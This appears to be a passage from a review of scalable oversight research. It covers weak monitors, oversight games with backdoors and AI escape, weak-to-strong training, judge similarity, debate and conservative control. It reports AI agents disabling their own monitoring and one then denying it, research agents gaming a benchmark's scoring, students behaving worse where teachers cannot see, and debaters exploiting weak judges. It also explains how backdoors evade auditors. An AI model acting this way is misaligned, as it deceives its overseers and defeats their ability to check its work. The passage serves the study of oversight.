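*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) found that weak monitors miss much of the sabotage that agents disguise, but catch more of it when they also receive the output of ordinary program-analysis tools. An agent may also interfere with the monitor itself, a risk that text detectors never face. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one of them had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

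## How weak supervision fares as the capability gap grows

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o caught most of a stronger model's cheating on programming tasks, but the experiment tested only one stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap widens by having up to 14 language models play against each other in games that imitate oversight. In each game, an overseer faces an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight.

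### Elo ratings and the four games

Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating G and the opponent has rating H, then

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, so an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

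Engels and colleagues rated every model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. These votes partly reflect what people like, so they measure ability imperfectly.

Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability between two plateaus. Players on the lower plateau have too little ability to play well, like a toddler at chess, while those on the upper one gain nothing from more ability, like two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models' ratings rose with general ability, then levelled off among those that had found the strategy.

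The four oversight games gave different results.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote on which player is secretly the killer | Helps both sides, the villagers more |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Helps the judge but not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor decides whether a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | Helps the attacker much more than the auditor |
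| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the monitor, with little effect on the AI |

It makes sense that the debaters' ratings stayed flat, because a more capable model argues better for both the false answer and the true one.

Backdoor Code is the most worrying of the four. The attacker had to alter a working program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong result on one input of the attacker's choice. More capable models managed this more often because they were better at writing working code, but auditors found their working backdoors as easily as those of less capable models.

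### Chains of overseers

A developer could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model, once it is trusted, to oversee the next. This avoids having a weak model oversee a much stronger one directly, but every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether this helps depends on whether the game favours the overseer when both players have equal general ability. The table shows the chance of controlling a model 400 points above the initial overseer, assuming each player's game skill rises one point for every point of general ability.

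| Overseer's rating advantage at equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

For example, suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, and in a two-step chain each opponent is 200 points more capable than its overseer. Each overseer is then 200 points ahead in the game, so it wins its step 76% of the time, and both steps succeed 58% of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier to win but adds chances to fail. If the game doesn't favour the overseer at all, a chain only adds chances to fail.

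Engels and colleagues use the ratings from their games to estimate how often a chain with the best number of steps would succeed across a gap of 400 points. The rate is 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and it falls further for larger gaps. The Debate rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time.

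These estimates go beyond the data. The 14 models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of only 274 points. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest auditors in not much more than half of their attempts. The 10.0% estimate assumes that attackers' ratings keep rising in a straight line. But attackers improved by writing backdoors that worked more often, and they can't improve much further that way once nearly every attempt works. The estimate may therefore be too pessimistic, unless stronger models also learn to hide their backdoors better.

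Other features of the game make it too easy for the auditor. As Engels and colleagues describe it, the auditor judges only programs that contain a backdoor, so one that flagged everything would never lose. In real use, such an auditor would stop all legitimate work. The backdoors were also simple and often obvious to people, whereas a real attack might be spread over several files.

The opponents in all four games misbehaved because they were instructed to. In Wargames, the AI only described its escape plans, and another language model decided whether they worked. A model that can describe a convincing escape may not be able to carry one out. The chain also relies on a model becoming trustworthy once its overseer has beaten it, but finding a backdoor in code the model wrote is a reason to trust that model less. The developer would still have to fix the model before using it as the next overseer.

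The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often oversight would fail in deployment. The differences between the games are more informative, because they show that whether a weaker overseer falls behind as models improve depends on the task. A developer can look for forms of oversight in which ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

### Weak models as teachers

In weak-to-strong training, a strong student often outperforms the weak teacher that labelled its examples. In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured its success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

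PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

One of their smaller experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly. A far stronger vision model classified 64.2% correctly when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 42%.

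A less capable student had a higher PGR, 58%, but its accuracy was only 60.7% because its ceiling was 63.7%. PGR measures how much of the possible improvement over the weak supervisor a student achieves when trained on weak labels, so the student with the higher PGR isn't necessarily more accurate.

In the main experiments, the effect of a wider gap depended on the task. As the student got larger, PGR rose on language tasks, and was often above 50% for the largest students, but it fell on chess puzzles, where it was close to zero with the weakest teachers. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This last result matters most for current practice, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

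Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This helped on the chess puzzles, where wide gaps had been the problem, but only a little on language tasks and not at all with preferences. Another method rewarded the student for staying confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse when the student was small.

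### Why teaching differs from detection

A student can outperform its teacher because many of the teacher's mistakes may cancel out. If the teacher mislabels a random 20 of 100 similar examples, the wrong labels have nothing in common, so the easiest pattern for the student to learn is the correct one. But if the teacher mislabels every example that contains a double negative, the student can learn that mistake as a rule.

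Burns and colleagues tested this by giving students labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on the teacher when it could easily reproduce the teacher's errors. In an extreme version, they added the teacher's verdict to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Even with the method that encourages confidence, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

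Burns and colleagues found in most of their experiments that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did. They warn that this may not last, because a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

A monitor can't rely on errors cancelling out in this way, because a single missed action can cause harm. A detector or monitor may also face someone trying to fool it, while the students in these experiments had no incentive to hide anything. Good results from weak teachers are therefore only indirect evidence that weak monitors will work, and the failures of text detectors are equally indirect evidence about weak teachers.

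The assumption that the student isn't hiding anything may fail as models improve. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, in which strong students behaved well where their teachers could judge them and worse where the teachers couldn't. The problem grew as the capability gap widened.

### Better methods and their limits

The PGR of weak-to-strong training rose sharply in 2026, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to teach a 4-billion-parameter model which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

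Several of the AI agents' methods compare the teacher's labels with what the student already seems to have learned. One compares each example's label with the labels of examples that the student represents similarly, then discards the half of the data whose labels fit worst. This method reached 75% on its own. A simpler method, which trains the student on the teacher's most confident labels first and then on the rest, reached 68%.

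The 97% somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some ran the code they were supposed to judge, and others worked out the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

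New tasks are a fairer test of the methods. The best method reached 94% on judging mathematics and 47% on judging code. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no significant improvement. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 78%, so the method that reached 97% may not have been tested on a large model.

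Other studies found conditions in which weak teachers do badly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), teachers labelled images that differed from those they had learned from, and the student ended up worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. This is a serious limitation because people who supervise a superhuman model will often have to judge work unlike anything they have seen. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) works out when a teacher's systematic biases, such as ones tied to demographic groups, stop the student from improving on the teacher, and proposes a remedy.

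The size of the gap matters too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A stronger judge isn't necessarily a better one if it has the same blind spots as the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. It builds on an older formula:

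similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82 by chance. If five of each model's ten mistakes are on the same questions, they agree on 90. Their similarity is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where unrelated mistakes score 0 and identical ones score 1. For multiple-choice questions, the new measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

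Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

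A less accurate judge can therefore catch more mistakes if its own mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. The table compares two hypothetical judges that flag every answer they disagree with.

| Judge | Judge's own mistakes | Mistakes shared with the model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but similar | 10 | 8 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 90 |
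| Less accurate, unrelated mistakes | 20 | 2 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |

The less accurate judge catches four times as many wrong answers but raises nine times as many false alarms. If someone can check the flags, it may well be the more useful judge.

This seems to contradict the experiments with Grover, in which detectors that resembled the generator found machine text more easily, but the tasks are different. Predicting which words Grover would choose helps a detector recognise its writing. A judge needs information the model lacked to notice that an answer is wrong, and a judge that shares the model's error will approve the answer. A developer might therefore start with a copy of its own model to check whether that model wrote a text, but a copy is a poor choice for checking whether the text is true.

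Differences between models also help in weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from teachers of 1 to 3 billion. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the teachers, which had already learned the task from correct labels. Part of the gain came from what the students already knew, and part came from things they learned from the teachers that they would not have learned from correct labels alone. The ideal teacher would be nearly as capable as its student but make different mistakes.

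Teachers and judges whose mistakes differ from those of the models they supervise may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. They aren't certain why, and they studied only questions with fixed answers. If the pattern also holds for judging conduct, a developer that buys a monitor from another company gets less protection than it might expect.

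### Weak judges of strong debaters

Debate is a way to give a weak judge access to a strong model's knowledge. Two equally strong models argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in a false argument may still recognise it when the other model points it out.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. For comparison, the judges also answered questions alone and after talking to a single adviser that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

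Judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser on every kind of task. That is a fairly easy standard to beat, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges clearly did better with debate than alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judges couldn't see. Even then, reading the article themselves helped judges more than debate did. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where everyone had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

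This weakens the case for debate as an answer to the capability gap. When the judge can't see a text, a debater can supply the missing information by quoting from it. It is harder to make up for a judge's weaker reasoning, since the judge still has to follow the argument. But stronger debaters modestly improved the judges' accuracy, even though they widened the capability gap.

Debate also had an advantage when the strong model could choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only from an adviser was convinced equally often whether the adviser's choice was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice. Training a model on a weak judge's verdicts is therefore less likely to reinforce the model's mistakes if the judge also hears from an opponent.

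Later studies suggest when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. The judge benefited only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims. In some pairings, judges did much less of their own checking when there was a critic. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

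Very weak judges may do better when strong models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average, but lowered the two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The result comes from a single pair of strong models.

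People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

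The comparison is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The AI judges in these examples started at about 85% accuracy, so they had much less room to improve than people who started below 50%. After the debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the panels of AI judges improved significantly, even with more members. When all the members were copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. In panels of different models, the reverse was true. This fits Goel and colleagues' warning about similar judges, since copies of one model add few new points of view.

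None of these experiments used models trained to debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Training against a judge therefore carries the same risk as training against a text detector. However, another study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that training with debate reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

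### Acting on weak judgments

A weak overseer may fail even when it has the right information. In Coffey and colleagues' simulated used-car sale, a monitor with 2 billion parameters read the reasoning of much larger seller models and warned buyers about a hidden fault, but the less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal anyway. It may be safer to decide in advance how to respond to a warning.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with several weak overseers at once. A strong agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. The proposals always include a safe default, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every action, and the system adds up how far those scores differ from the scores for the default. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

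usefulness − λ × total difference from the default

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. If it is zero, the agent acts without restriction, and if it is high enough, the agent always takes the safe default. The system raises λ after each harmful action and lowers it slightly after each harmless one. If the target is at most 5% harmful actions, each harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it. The increases and decreases balance when one action in 20 is harmful, so over time the share of harmful actions settles at or below the target.

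On a set of programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned stronger agent close to the chosen rate of harm. The mathematical guarantee does not depend on how capable the overseers are. If they can't tell harmful actions from useful ones, λ rises until the agent mostly does nothing, so a wider capability gap reduces the agent's usefulness rather than its safety.

This works only if someone finds out afterwards which actions were harmful. A backdoor that nobody discovers would count as harmless and make the system less cautious. And the guarantee covers the average over many actions, so it offers little protection against a single disaster.
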